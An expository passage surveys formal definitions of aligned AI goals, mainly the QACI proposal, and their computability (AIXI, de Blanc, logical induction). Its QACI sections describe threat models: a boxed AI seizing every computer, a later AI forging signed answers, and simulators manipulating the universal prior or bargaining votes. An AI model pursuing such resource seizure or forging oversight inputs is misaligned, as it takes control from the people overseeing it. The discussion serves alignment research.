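| 3 | Larger | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |

The total is 9/10. The four surviving cases have a combined mass of only 0.4, so their average is the total divided by 0.4, or 2.25. QACI divides in this way at some steps and not at others, and the choice matters a lot.

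One distribution appears throughout. *Kolmogorov simplicity*, written K⁻, gives every object some mass and gives simple objects more. Leake and Persson suggest making K⁻(x) proportional to

Σ 1 / (2^|i| × (n + 1))²,

summed over every input i and number of steps n for which a universal computer started on i has x on its tape after n steps. Each extra bit of input divides the weight by four, and slow computations also lose weight. An object that contains the same information twice pays for it only about once.

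### Which worlds exist, and when

QACI begins with every universe that a computer could run. Each universe's starting state α fixes its initial conditions and laws, and states with shorter descriptions get more mass. Leake and Persson sketch the computer as a universal quantum Turing machine, because an ordinary one might need exponentially more time to run a quantum world like ours.

Each universe then passes through a series of world-states, and the weight of step n is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², so later states get less. A state a million steps in gets about 6 × 10^−13. If the weight halved at every step instead, that state would get about 2^−1,000,000, and anything as late as human history would hardly count. Leake calls a state's weight "realityfluid", meaning how real the state is, not how strongly anyone believes in it. One reader of the dialogue objected that nobody can simply decide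 on 1/n². Leake defends the rule by saying that the weights must have a finite sum, that the rule is simple, and that one has to pick something.

The formula also needs a measure of how far one state lies in the future of another:

F(ω₁, ω₂) = c × Σ w(n₁) × w(n₂) × s(n₁, ω₁) × s(n₁ + n₂, ω₂), summed over n₁ and n₂.

Here w is the quadratic weight, c is a constant that normalizes the masses, and s(n, ω) is the quantum probability that a universe starting from α is in state ω after n steps. So ω₂ counts as being in the future of ω₁ to the extent that the universe reaches ω₁ at some time and ω₂ later.

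In a universe with many quantum branches, this definition of "future" also includes later states on other branches, because both probabilities start from α and nothing in the product requires ω₂ to come from ω₁. Even a later state on a branch where Ada was never born gets mass. A state that the universe never reaches has s = 0 at every step and therefore has no future. On this sketch, the altered question can have an answer only if some branch contains that question. Quantum randomness would supply such a branch, but an ordinary random-number program might not. An earlier post, *QACI: the problem of blob location*, pointed out that changing a quantum-random file might just mean finding the timeline in which the file was different. Leake says she isn't very confident in this part of the mathematics and would like someone who knows physics to check it.

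### Finding a file without knowing the physics

Diamonds and minds are hard to locate in an unfamiliar physics because nobody can define them exactly. A file is a fixed string of bits, so a program either extracts that string from a world-state or doesn't. This makes it possible to define the file Ada had open without defining Ada. Leake compares the method to an incantation, a pattern so long and particular that it is unlikely to occur anywhere else.

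The *location function* Loc searches for the file b in a universe α. It also takes a distribution δ over the world-states to search and some shared information ξ. It returns a distribution over *insertion functions* γ, each of which maps any replacement file to the world-state that would have contained it.

1. Draw two programs, f and g, with simpler pairs getting more mass. The program f splits a world-state into a file and everything else, τ. The program g puts a file and τ back together.
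2. Find the world-states in δ from which f extracts b. Keep only those with the highest mass, which should be the earliest.
3. Require that the pair also work for every other file of the same length. If g inserts a file, f must get the same file back, with τ unchanged.
4. For each possible replacement file b′, multiply the masses by the following fraction, and average over all b′:

SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (running time of g + running time of f).

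SimilarPasts is large when the original world-state ω and the altered one share much of their history. So the best locations use short, fast programs, lie early in δ, and change the file without disturbing the past. The shared information ξ might describe how to read a certain laptop's memory. Every search in the calculation can use ξ, but the formula penalises its complexity only once. This favours finding the question and the answer in the same way.

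The length of the file matters because a program could use almost any location to produce a short one. Suppose b is only three bits long, 101. A program could read any three bits in the universe and flip the wrong ones, and specifying the flips would add three bits to the program. For a one-gigabyte file, the same trick takes about eight billion extra bits, which should be far more than it takes to describe physics and Ada's computer. Leake does not let ξ draw on the files that the formula is looking for, because f could then supply their contents itself instead of finding them in the world.

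### Asking a question and recognising the answer

Finding the question is easier than finding the answer because we know in advance what the question file contains, but not what Ada would have written. If the formula accepted any string in the future of the question, it would select the strings that are easiest to find, such as a long row of zeros in unused memory.

Leake and Persson therefore have Ada sign her answers. If π is the text of her answer and q′ the question she received, the file she saves is

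Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π followed by q′), followed by π.

A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and even a small change to the text changes the whole string. The signature here is 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes. It makes even a one-word answer unmistakable and ties the answer to the question. This partly makes up for the looseness about quantum branches, since normally only someone who had seen q′ would use this signature.

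The query is then a short formula. For a given universe, question location γ_q and counterfactual question q′, the mass of an answer π is

QACI(q′)(π) = M[1], with γ_r drawn from Loc(α, F(γ_q(q′), ·), Sign(π, q′), ξ).

The formula replaces the random file with q′, searches the futures of that altered world for a file containing π and the matching signature, and adds up the mass of all the ways of finding one. This gives a distribution over answers, which Leake prefers to a single best answer because whoever uses the query can try the next candidate if the first is gibberish.

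### A deliberation made of single weeks

A week is not long enough to solve ethics, but Ada's answer can be a mathematical expression that contains further queries. She might write up her progress and ask for the answer she would give if those notes were the question. The next Ada reads the notes, adds a week's thought and passes them on. A chain of 52,000 such weeks contains about a thousand years of work, though each Ada experiences only one week of it. The expressions can also refer to any mathematical quantity Ada can define, so a question to the next Ada can include the answer to a problem that no computer could solve.

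This avoids the solitude that worried critics of Christiano's version, because the altered world-state is a whole world in which Ada still has a telephone, colleagues and a library. But if she can read the question, she will realise that she is probably living in a hypothetical. Leake accepts that this could drive someone mad, but claims that some people, herself included, understand the idea well enough to carry on with the task.

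An accident, such as a truck hitting Ada, could ruin one of the weeks, so Leake proposes sending out many queries at once and having later ones compare the results. If each week has a 1% chance of going wrong, a single chain of 100 weeks has only a 37% chance of success. With three parallel copies at every stage, the chance that all three fail at a given stage is about one in a million, and the whole chain's chance of success rises to 99.99%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but every copy begins with the same woman at the same moment, so a truck that is already on its way may hit all of them, and they all share her blind spots.

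Readers of *The formal goal is a pointer* questioned its author about whose values should count. One asked whether Mao Zedong and the convicted financier Sam Bankman-Fried lacked good values or merely made mistakes in pursuing them. The author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would arrive at almost the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. The author conceded that if this is wrong, it is a huge problem, and the only sure remedy is to be the person whose values count. Even that worried the reader, because someone given control of the universe may not keep the values they had in ordinary life. The reader would rather improve how people reason together and then direct the AI to a process that most of them could trust. QACI could include several people in its interval, but somebody would still have to choose them.

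### From answers to a score for each action

In the opening question, Ada is asked for a *scoring function*, which gives every available action a number from 0 to 1. A procedure called EvalMath evaluates her answer as mathematics. For example, "1+2" evaluates to 3, but "hello" evaluates to nothing, and answers that can't be evaluated are discarded. A valid answer is a function that takes the located universe, the question's location and the other inputs, and returns a scoring function u. The mass of u is the total mass of the answers that produce it.

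The formula must also decide which universe it is in. Leake and Persson add two further files, called observations. They might contain the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and an explanation of the whole plan. Someone creates one observation, μ₁, before the question, and the other, μ₂, after the question but before launching the AI. The final score of an action a is

Score(a) = M[Normalize(QACI₀)(u) × u(a)],

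summed over all starting states α, all shared information ξ, all locations of μ₁, μ₂ and the question, and all scoring functions u. QACI₀ is the distribution of scoring functions that results from the opening question, and "Normalize" rescales its masses to add up to 1. The question and μ₂ must lie in the future of μ₁, and μ₂ must lie in the future of the question more than the question lies in the future of μ₂.

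Each way of finding the three files in some universe adds weight to whatever scoring functions Ada would have returned there, and simpler, more natural ways add more weight.

Leake and Persson considered having Ada return a utility function over worlds, but saw no benefit in it. Ada receives α, so she can define an action's score by its consequences in that universe. As in Christiano's construction, this leaves the choice of domain to her. The score is also a fixed mathematical fact that takes no input from the AI, so the AI can't raise it by tampering.

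The AI in this plan produces one action and stops. People then carry out the action, perhaps by running it as a command on a computer. Leake expects the action to be a program that builds a better AI. The first AI's only goal is to find a string with a high score, whatever the effect on the world. It would seize every computer on Earth to improve its guess, so the designers must seal it off from the world except for the action it returns. A reader of the dialogue objected that such an AI would have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful. He wanted a system whose abilities people could increase gradually, and only as far as necessary.

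### When the search finds the wrong file

Leake distinguishes two kinds of wrong location. At a naive location, the programs f and g happen to extract the right string, but inserting another file there produces garbage. At an adversarial location, somebody has arranged for the search to succeed.

She hopes that naive errors will average out, with some garbage favouring an action and some opposing it. EvalMath helps, since most garbage isn't valid mathematics, but the rescaling step makes the problem worse. It sensibly keeps a correct location from losing weight just because Ada's answer was long and hard to find, but it does the same for wrong locations. Suppose the formula locates the question in the wrong place, where nobody ever answers it, and the only "answers" are accidents with a total mass of 10^−1000. Rescaling raises that total to 1, so the location counts at its full weight. The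 accidents may not cancel out either, because short formulas are the easiest to find by chance everywhere, so wrong locations would tend to favour the same ones.

Adversarial errors are more dangerous. An AI that later took over the region around Earth could fill it with forged answers that have valid signatures and recommend whatever served its goals. *QACI: the problem of blob location* therefore calls for the answer to come before the AI's launch. The published formula puts the question before μ₂ but imposes no such condition on the answer. It relies on the rule that Loc keeps only the earliest states in which f finds the file.

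That rule works against exact imitations, but it applies separately to each pair of programs. A forger who wrote the answer conspicuously, say in the arrangement of a billion satellites, would use a different and perhaps simpler f. If the forgery comes a thousand times as long after the question as Ada's answer, the quadratic rule cuts its weight by a factor of about a million. But an extracting program only ten bits shorter makes up for this, because 4^10 is also about a million.

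Distant aliens might forge the question itself. They can't know what Ada's random file contains, but a quantum random generator produces each possible file on some branch. The tiny weight of each branch doesn't protect us, because our own branch has the same disadvantage if Ada's file came from such a generator. Leake lists this among the things she would most like a physicist to check.

### Manipulating the universal prior

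*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, warned that sampling from so many sets of programs could allow "demons in the solomonoff prior". The worry applies to any decision that depends on a universal prior.

1. The prior includes every computable universe, and some universes with very short programs probably contain intelligent life.
2. Some of those beings may realise that people in other universes use the prior to make important decisions.
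3. A hypothesis consists of a universe plus a rule for reading data out of it. The beings can arrange for a simple rule to read out data that they have chosen.
4. They produce data that match what the decision-maker has seen so far, perhaps by simulating her world. Their hypothesis then fits the evidence as well as the true one does.
5. At the moment that matters, their data depart from the truth in whatever direction suits them.

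The beings have an advantage because the rule for reading their data can be shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that our physics and theirs each take 500 bits to describe. Picking out one computer's memory on one planet in our universe takes another 300 bits, while the beings can put their data somewhere that takes only 50 bits to describe. If they divide their efforts among 2^100 possible targets, specifying the target adds 100 bits. The manipulated hypothesis then takes 650 bits and the true one 800. Under a prior that halves the weight for each bit, the manipulated hypothesis gets 2^150 times as much weight as the true one.

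Nobody knows the real figures, and the argument fails if they differ from those assumed. The beings must work out which decisions matter and which of many slightly different priors the decision-maker uses. They also need enough computing power to imitate her world, which counts against them if the prior penalises long computations. Beings with different aims may also work against each other. Still, nobody has shown that the true hypothesis would receive the most weight, and someone who relies on the prior for a decision about the whole future gives these beings the strongest possible reason to try to manipulate it.

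Simulators could manipulate QACI at several points, because it sums over starting states, the shared information ξ and the programs that find files. Its penalties for running time and lateness count against simulations, and its long observations force simulators to reproduce much of Earth. But a faithful simulation would contain Ada, her question and everything in Wikipedia. The simulators could run it without interfering until the question appeared, then write the answer themselves.

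The simulators could win with a minority of the vote. Suppose Ada's scoring functions give 0.6 to a helpful action and 0.5 to one that benefits the simulators, while the forged functions give the same actions 0 and 1. The simulators then win with just over 9% of the total weight, because the forged scores span the whole scale while Ada's differ by only 0.1. Leake and Persson tentatively suggest replacing the average with a bargaining method called Rose, which is supposed to make threats between scoring functions less effective. Leake has also considered treating extreme scores as less probable, or giving each function a limited number of votes to distribute.

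PreDCA would try to recognise and discard hypotheses with hostile simulators. Leake hopes instead that Ada will find a good decision theory during her deliberation and write it into her answer. This could help against simulators who bargain or make threats, but not in the hypotheses where the simulators wrote the answer. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges this, saying that the system can fail earlier if the wrong programs control most of the mass.

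### The missing hash function

ExpensiveHash has a list of requirements but no definition. People must be able to compute it, but the AI must be unable to, even by superhumanly clever methods. Leake and Persson suggest choosing a function that needs a quantum computer and confining the AI to ordinary computers. Different texts should rarely share a hash. Computing the hash should also take longer than the time available to the correct versions of f and g.

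The last requirement is meant to prevent a trick like the one with the three-bit file. Suppose f reads a stretch of memory that is all zeros, computes the signed version of some short answer π, and flips the bits needed to produce it. f has then "found" π where Ada wrote nothing. A short program can compute the flips from π and the question, so specifying them no longer takes billions of bits. Only the time penalty remains, and it is weak. A hash that takes 10^20 steps reduces the weight about as much as 33 extra bits of program would.

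It is also unclear whether any hash could be slow enough. The program f has to return τ, which describes the entire rest of the universe. If f writes τ out in full, it needs at least one step per bit, which is far more steps than any computer inside that universe could perform in Ada's week. The time for any hash Ada can compute is negligible in comparison, so honest and dishonest programs run for practically the same time. A machine that edits the world-state in place would avoid the copying, but the formula would then depend heavily on the choice of machine.

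Leake and Persson hope eventually to define the hash so that the formula can check that neither f and g nor the AI is computing it. Leake also suggests requiring that f and g be agents that are trying to find the file in the intended way. That would bring back the problem of recognising agents and their goals, which locating files was meant to avoid.

QACI therefore fails the first of the five tests for now, in a part of the proposal where the details determine which answer is selected. It does better on changes in physics, since the search covers every computable physics from the start.

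### The programme since 2023

Leake ends the dialogue with a list of open problems. Besides the hash, the physics and the bargaining, the list includes making the scheme work for an AI that acts more than once, and keeping anyone from launching an unaligned superintelligence during one of Ada's hypothetical weeks. Longer deliberation increases that last danger, because each query adds another week in which a launch could happen. Leake says her education wasn't in mathematics, and she worked out the formulas herself because hardly anyone else would.

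Some of the later work may never have become public. Leake has unlisted several of her posts because she worried that people were careless with ideas that could speed up dangerous AI. In the dialogue, she also asks readers not to publish progress on several of the open problems. In June 2025, her profile on the forum LessWrong still described her as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, and the organisation's donation page was still online in March 2026. As of October 2026, Orthogonal does not appear to have published a completed formula or announced an end to the work.

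## Working out how far a definition is from computable

Nobody can calculate the value of any goal described so far, but the reasons differ. One goal might need more computing time than the universe allows, another might need an endless search, and another might have no value to find. We can tell these cases apart by asking four questions in the following order.

1. Does the definition give every world exactly one finite value? If it doesn't, the goal is not well defined.
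2. Could a program work out that value to any requested accuracy and then stop? If so, the goal is computable, though it is intractable if no physical computer could finish the job.
3. Could a program at least produce estimates that eventually stay as close to the value as anyone asks, even if nobody could tell when? If so, the goal is *limit computable*.
4. If no program can do that either, how far beyond the limit does the goal lie?

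### Three questions about halting

"Does this program stop within a million steps?" is easy to answer by running the program for a million steps.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. No program solves it in every case, but a machine can display an answer that is eventually right. It displays "no" while it runs the given program and switches to "yes" if that program stops. The display changes at most once, but an observer who sees "no" can't tell whether it is final.

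The question "Does this program stop on every input?" is even harder. Running the program on 1, 2, 3 and so on can confirm that it stops on those inputs, but there are always more to try, and a run that will never stop looks just like a slow one. No method of guessing eventually settles on the right answer for every program. A machine could do this only with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions instantly. The machine would go through the inputs and display "yes" until the oracle reported one on which the program runs forever.

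Logicians extend this into the arithmetical hierarchy, in which the machines at each level can consult an oracle for the level below. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped and will be close to the truth if it has run for long enough. They argue that a theoretical ideal above this level would be useless for guiding practical research. The same standard seems right for a moral goal, because an agent that can't evaluate its goal needs estimates that improve.

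A small change to a definition can raise its level. For example, a machine can approximate the universal prior by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever its output matches the data. The estimate rises towards the true value and never falls. Predicting the next symbol means dividing one such number by another, and the estimated ratio can rise or fall, but it is still limit computable. Excluding programs that print a few symbols and then print nothing more would require determining whether each program prints symbols forever, which is as hard as determining whether a program stops on every input. Leike and Hutter report that this version of the prior is not limit computable, at least for some choices of programming language.

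Counting the endless searches nested inside a definition gives an upper limit on its level. The true level may be lower, because some of the searches may be avoidable. To prove that a function is uncomputable, we have to show that computing it would let us do something no program can do.

### The button

Demski's button is worth 10 if someone ever pushes it and −10 if nobody does. No program can evaluate it, whether by simply scanning for a push or by a cleverer method.

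1. Give the program the history in which nobody ever pushes the button, 000…, and ask for an answer within 1 of the truth. It must print a number between −11 and −9 and stop.
2. By then it has read only finitely many days. Call the last of them day N.
3. Now give it a history in which the only push comes on day N + 1. It reads the same N zeros, goes through the same steps and prints the same number.
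4. The correct value is now 10, so the program is wrong by at least 19.

No such program can exist, because a program that stops can't tell "never" from "later".

The argument about buttons extends to every computable utility function over endless histories. Each such function is continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This is because if a program computes a utility to within ε after reading N days, then all histories with the same first N days have utilities within 2ε of each other.

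However, some continuous functions are uncomputable. Suppose day n adds 2^−n to the utility if it is sunny and the nth program on a list of all programs eventually halts. Late days hardly affect the total, so the function is continuous. But a program that computed it could solve the halting problem, since a history in which only day n is sunny has utility 2^−n if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't.

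A reader of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* suggested that if only the button matters, we could use just two possible worlds, "pushed" and "never pushed", which would make the utility function trivial to compute. Demski replied that an agent observes whether someone pushes the button on a given day, but never observes whether anyone ever will. The reader is right that computability depends on how we describe a world, but a physical description doesn't include a summary of the world's endless future. If we describe a world by the program that generates it, as QACI does, whether anyone ever pushes the button becomes a halting question.

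Some moral preferences have the same form. Someone might want humanity never to die out, and think extinction equally bad whenever it comes. No finite stretch of history can show that this wish has come true.

### Whether goals should depend on an endless future

Demski thinks a theory of rational agents should allow such preferences. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent evaluates events directly, so it needs only a probability that someone will push the button, which it can update every day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for "never", 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After three days without a push, the probability of a push at any later time is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. After ten days it is about −9.98. The agent can compute all these numbers easily, although no program can compute the utility function behind them. (An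 agent with these beliefs and control of the button would simply push it at once.)

Kosoy doubts that the expectations are often computable. In her counterexample, coin flips determine a random program before the first day, and someone pushes the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. A machine can compute the probability of any finite stretch of days, because a program that halts within n steps has read at most n coin flips. But the probability that anyone ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω. No program can compute Ω, so the expected utility, 20Ω − 10, is uncomputable too.

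Moral goals that use the universal prior look more like Kosoy's example than Demski's, because that prior is a lottery over programs. Ω is still limit computable, because a machine can run more and more programs and add up the probabilities of those that have halted. Kosoy's agent could therefore keep improving its estimates.

Kosoy also objects that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. In the original button example, the optimal policy is to push the button immediately. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a variant with no optimal policy, in which first pushing the button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pushing on day 10 is worth 0.9 and pushing on day 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting another day is always better, but never pushing is worth 0.

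Demski would settle for a limit on the agent's loss. That works well here, since an agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can push the button on day 100. He wants the theory to cover the widest possible range of coherent preferences, so that it doesn't exclude preferences people actually have. But he concedes that an agent based on logical induction might put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to do it soon, even though people watching might reasonably urge it to push.

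Lacking an optimal policy is therefore less damaging than lacking computable expectations. Neither objection shows that it is irrational to want humanity never to die out. But Kosoy can fairly reply that a theory that can't yet handle computable goals is unlikely to handle this one.

### Goals that have no value

An uncomputable goal can still have an exact value in every world, while some simpler goals, such as maximizing total welfare, do not. In an endless row of stations like Nora's, the occupants might have welfare 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Adding these numbers in order gives about 0.69. Repeatedly adding one happy station and then two unhappy ones counts exactly the same people but gives about 0.35. Riemann proved that reordering a series of this kind can produce any total. The stations at least have an obvious order because they are in a row, but people scattered through infinite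 space do not.

Sums like Oesterheld's can have the same problem, so he suggests comparing two histories term by term, subtracting first and adding afterwards. Suppose everyone in an endless world has welfare 2 in one history and 1 in another. Both totals are infinite, but every difference is 1, so the first history is better. This doesn't always work. If the terms are 1, 0, 1, 0… in one history and 0, 1, 0, 1… in the other, the running total of the differences alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Oesterheld says that such histories are arguably incomparable or about equally good. Term-by-term comparison can rank many histories, but it doesn't provide a utility function, and in a gamble, an infinite difference with any nonzero probability would outweigh every finite one.

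Discounting makes the total finite. If welfare on day t counts for 0.99^t and nobody's daily total exceeds 1, one person's lifetime total can't exceed 100, even if the person lives forever. Everything after the first thousand days adds at most 0.0043, so a program can compute the total accurately without reading the rest. But a day of suffering a thousand days from now counts about 23,000 times less than one today, which is hard to defend morally. Discounting would also make pushing the button very late almost as bad as never pushing it, so the new function would no longer express the original preference.

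Even if every world has a finite value, the average of those values may be undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves this for an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and receives a number back. The agent's hypotheses include every computable environment that fits its past observations. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, its expected utility is undefined. The proof uses numbers that short programs can output but that grow faster than any computable function.

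1. For each x, let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs prints on the chosen input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function stays above B forever, since such a function would itself be one of the programs.
2. Turn each of these programs into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with all past observations, then runs the program and returns something whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number the program prints.
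3. The prior can't make such hypotheses negligible, because de Blanc assumes that a computable function gives a positive lower bound on each one's probability.
4. B therefore outgrows the reciprocals of these probabilities infinitely often. Each time, probability multiplied by utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

A hypothesis that predicts 10^(10^100) happy lives might take only 500 bits to describe. Its weight is then about 2^−500, or 10^−150, and multiplying the number of lives by that weight barely changes its exponent. Other hypotheses predict equally vast numbers of miserable lives, and there is no reason for the happy and miserable lives to cancel out.

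De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to policies and endless sequences of observations. The utility function needn't be computable, as long as a program can recognise from finite stretches of observations that the utility exceeds higher and higher amounts. The result doesn't directly cover goals that depend on what the agent can't observe, though de Blanc thinks a generalisation may be possible.

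He also gives the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's observations as an example of an uncomputable utility function that avoids the problem. In his sample prior, the nth program on a list has a weight proportional to 2^−n, while the complexity of its output grows only about as fast as log n. The expected value is therefore finite even though the function is unbounded and uncomputable, whereas some computable utility functions have no expected value.

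De Blanc's other repairs are to consider fewer hypotheses or, most simply, to bound the utility function. A bound makes every average exist, but it has moral consequences. Suppose a world with W equally good lives has utility W / (W + 10 billion). The first ten billion lives add 0.5, but adding ten billion lives to a trillion adds about 0.0001, roughly 5,000 times less. All worlds with infinitely many such lives get the same utility, 1, even if half the people in one of them suffer before their lives improve.

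### Computable goals and uncomputable agents

AIXI, the ideal learning agent that tries to maximise its rewards, has a computable goal if its discounting is computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that the agent itself is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Then some computable environment could run that program, giving a reward of 0 while AIXI acted as predicted and a reward of 1 at every step after it deviated. AIXI would always act as predicted, so it would always receive 0 and learn to expect almost no reward. But this environment has some positive weight w in the prior, and nothing AIXI observes counts against it, so deviating must be worth at least w. Eventually that is more than AIXI expects from carrying on, so it would have to deviate, contradicting the prediction.

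Requiring an exactly optimal action is part of the difficulty. If two actions have equal value, computing more digits never establishes that they are tied, because the values could still differ at a later digit. An agent that accepts any action within some margin ε of the best doesn't need to detect ties. Leike and Hutter obtain the following upper bounds for agents with discounted rewards and no final time step.

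| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting rewards even if the history later ends | At most one level beyond the limit | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | At most two levels beyond the limit | At most one level beyond the limit |

The last row is the original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon. It is harder to approximate, and it also recommends odd choices. If the agent must choose between a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and a tiny reward in a world that continues with no further rewards, it takes the tiny reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), finds that agents seeking information or entropy over a finite period also have limit-computable policies within ε of optimal, so the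 approach isn't restricted to agents that pursue rewards.

For a moral goal, though, ε may not be small. On the bounded scale above, a margin of 0.0001 lets an agent in a world of a trillion people ignore ten billion lives.

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy then exists. They also have to decide how to handle hypotheses that stop making predictions partway through a history, since no program can identify and remove them all. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the history ends, or as complete ignorance of what comes next. Under the second reading, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst possible continuation.

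The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can choose a safe reward of 1 in every round, or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance each time that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If breaking off means no further reward, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing 1 is worth 1. On the ignorance reading, the agent's value after a break is that of the worst continuation, which still gives 1 in every round because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3 by their formula, which makes it the better policy.

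A formal moral goal has to settle this too, by stating what an unfinished history is worth. If it counts only the welfare accumulated so far, an agent that expects mostly suffering has a reason to end the history. The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a nonnegative continuous utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. On the other reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that pessimism is justified, and they plan to study utility functions higher in the hierarchy.

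### Where the main proposals fall

Oesterheld and Ku have commented on the computability of their own proposals. The other verdicts below follow from the definitions themselves.

| Proposal | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld's sum | Uncomputable, and may diverge | Oesterheld |
| | Probably beyond the limit, once someone fixes its open terms | The definition |
| Christiano's 2012 definition | Intractable if the brain model is given; otherwise limit computable | The definition |
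| MetaEthical AI | Uncomputable only in its use of Kolmogorov complexity, and otherwise extremely costly | Ku |
| | Limit computable as written | The definition |
| PreDCA | Not yet well defined, and uncomputable even apart from that | The definition |
| QACI | Not yet well defined, and beyond the limit even apart from that | The definition |

Oesterheld attributes the formula's uncomputability to its sums over all structures, states and utility functions, together with the universal prior. There are uncountably many utility functions, but he notes that this prior gives the uncomputable ones a probability of zero, which leaves a sum with countably many terms. He doesn't mention that, as a result, nobody can count as having a preference like the wish that humanity never die out, because the formula gives all such preferences no weight. The prior must also separate the programs that define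 a utility for every history from those that run forever on some histories. This resembles asking whether a program stops on every input, so the formula probably can't be computed even in the limit.

Christiano's definition describes a program that would finish once Ada output her number, so U is computable, although no physical computer could complete the computation. Some short program also prints U, because U is a single number. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could find U by following the definition. That requires finding the model that best explains the recordings of Ada's brain. If "best" means the shortest program that reproduces them, a search can keep finding shorter models but may never show that one is the shortest, because shorter candidates may still be running. Limiting each candidate's running time would remove this problem.

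The proposed safeguards for Ada leave the definition computable in the limit. If U is 0 when her deliberation never ends, a machine can display 0 unless and until it ends. If her computer can report whether programs halt, she asks it only finitely many questions before she finishes, and a machine can keep correcting its guesses at the answers.

Kolmogorov complexity, the part of MetaEthical AI that Ku calls uncomputable, is limit computable for the same reason as Christiano's brain model. A machine can record the length of the shortest program found so far and update it when it finds a shorter one. Ku's suggested finite approximation would make the goal computable but still intractable. PreDCA also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but it fails the first question because its classifier has no definition.

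QACI's measure of simplicity unexpectedly avoids the halting problem. It gives little weight to long inputs and late steps, so a program can compute it to any accuracy by ignoring those beyond some point. Ada's answer can reintroduce the problem, because it may refer to any mathematical quantity she can define. She could make an action's score depend on whether a certain program stops on every input, or on a question still higher in the hierarchy, so no fixed level of the hierarchy covers everything she might write.

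If she could also refer to the procedure that evaluates her answer, she might write "1 if this expression evaluates to 0, and 0 otherwise", which has no consistent value. Besides the missing hash function, a complete definition of QACI needs a rule that excludes such answers.

### The claim that harm cannot be specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete, and compares this limit to the halting problem. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless. Its entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are about the classification before consulting a specification I, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem says that

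I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever O is external to the specification. The proof sketch is that an external O contains information missing from I, while a perfect specification would be missing nothing.

This assumes what it should prove, because a specification can correctly state what counts as harm even if something outside it determines that. Suppose the only harm in Nora's station is a temperature below ten degrees, and the rulebook says exactly that. The rulebook then removes all the uncertainty, and the two quantities are equal. Young illustrates the gap with 1,000 medical triage cases in which human disagreement gives an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4. Those figures would show that this system falls short, or that people mean different things by harm, but they wouldn't show that every specification must fail. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's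 assumptions.

Even if the theorem were true, it would be about a different problem. Demski's button function is uncomputable even though it is completely specified. A rule that equates all harm with low temperatures is computable, but it is wrong. Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation is needed, so a definition that determines the value of every world contains all the information about those values, even if nobody can extract it. Young's examples do show how hard it is to agree on what harm is, as when doctors must choose between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient. A formal goal has to define harm correctly, and we can't tell whether it does from its place in the arithmetical hierarchy.

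## Choosing actions when the utility can only be estimated

An agent can maximise the expected value of a utility function it can't compute, as long as it has credences about what the function's definition implies. Suppose action A has utility 10 if a mathematical sentence is true and 0 if it is false, while action B has utility 6 either way. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in the sentence expects a utility of 7 from A, so it chooses A. For a moral goal, the sentence might be "Ada's deliberation would conclude that hens count as much as people", with the deliberation defined mathematically.

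The calculation is as easy as the one for the umbrella, but it is harder to say where the 0.7 should come from. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show why ordinary probability theory can't help, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a credence of 1, as they do for 1 + 1 = 2, and if it is false, they require a credence of 0. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit and sensibly says 10% breaks these laws either way. Earlier writers suggested suspending the requirements until someone proves or disproves the claim, but that doesn't tell the agent what to believe in the meantime.

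### Prices on mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats the agent's credences as prices in a market.

1. A slow deductive process proves theorems one after another, for ever.
2. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent names a price for each share, and this price is its credence.
3. Traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader is a strategy that an efficient program can generate, where "efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.
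4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit.

The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

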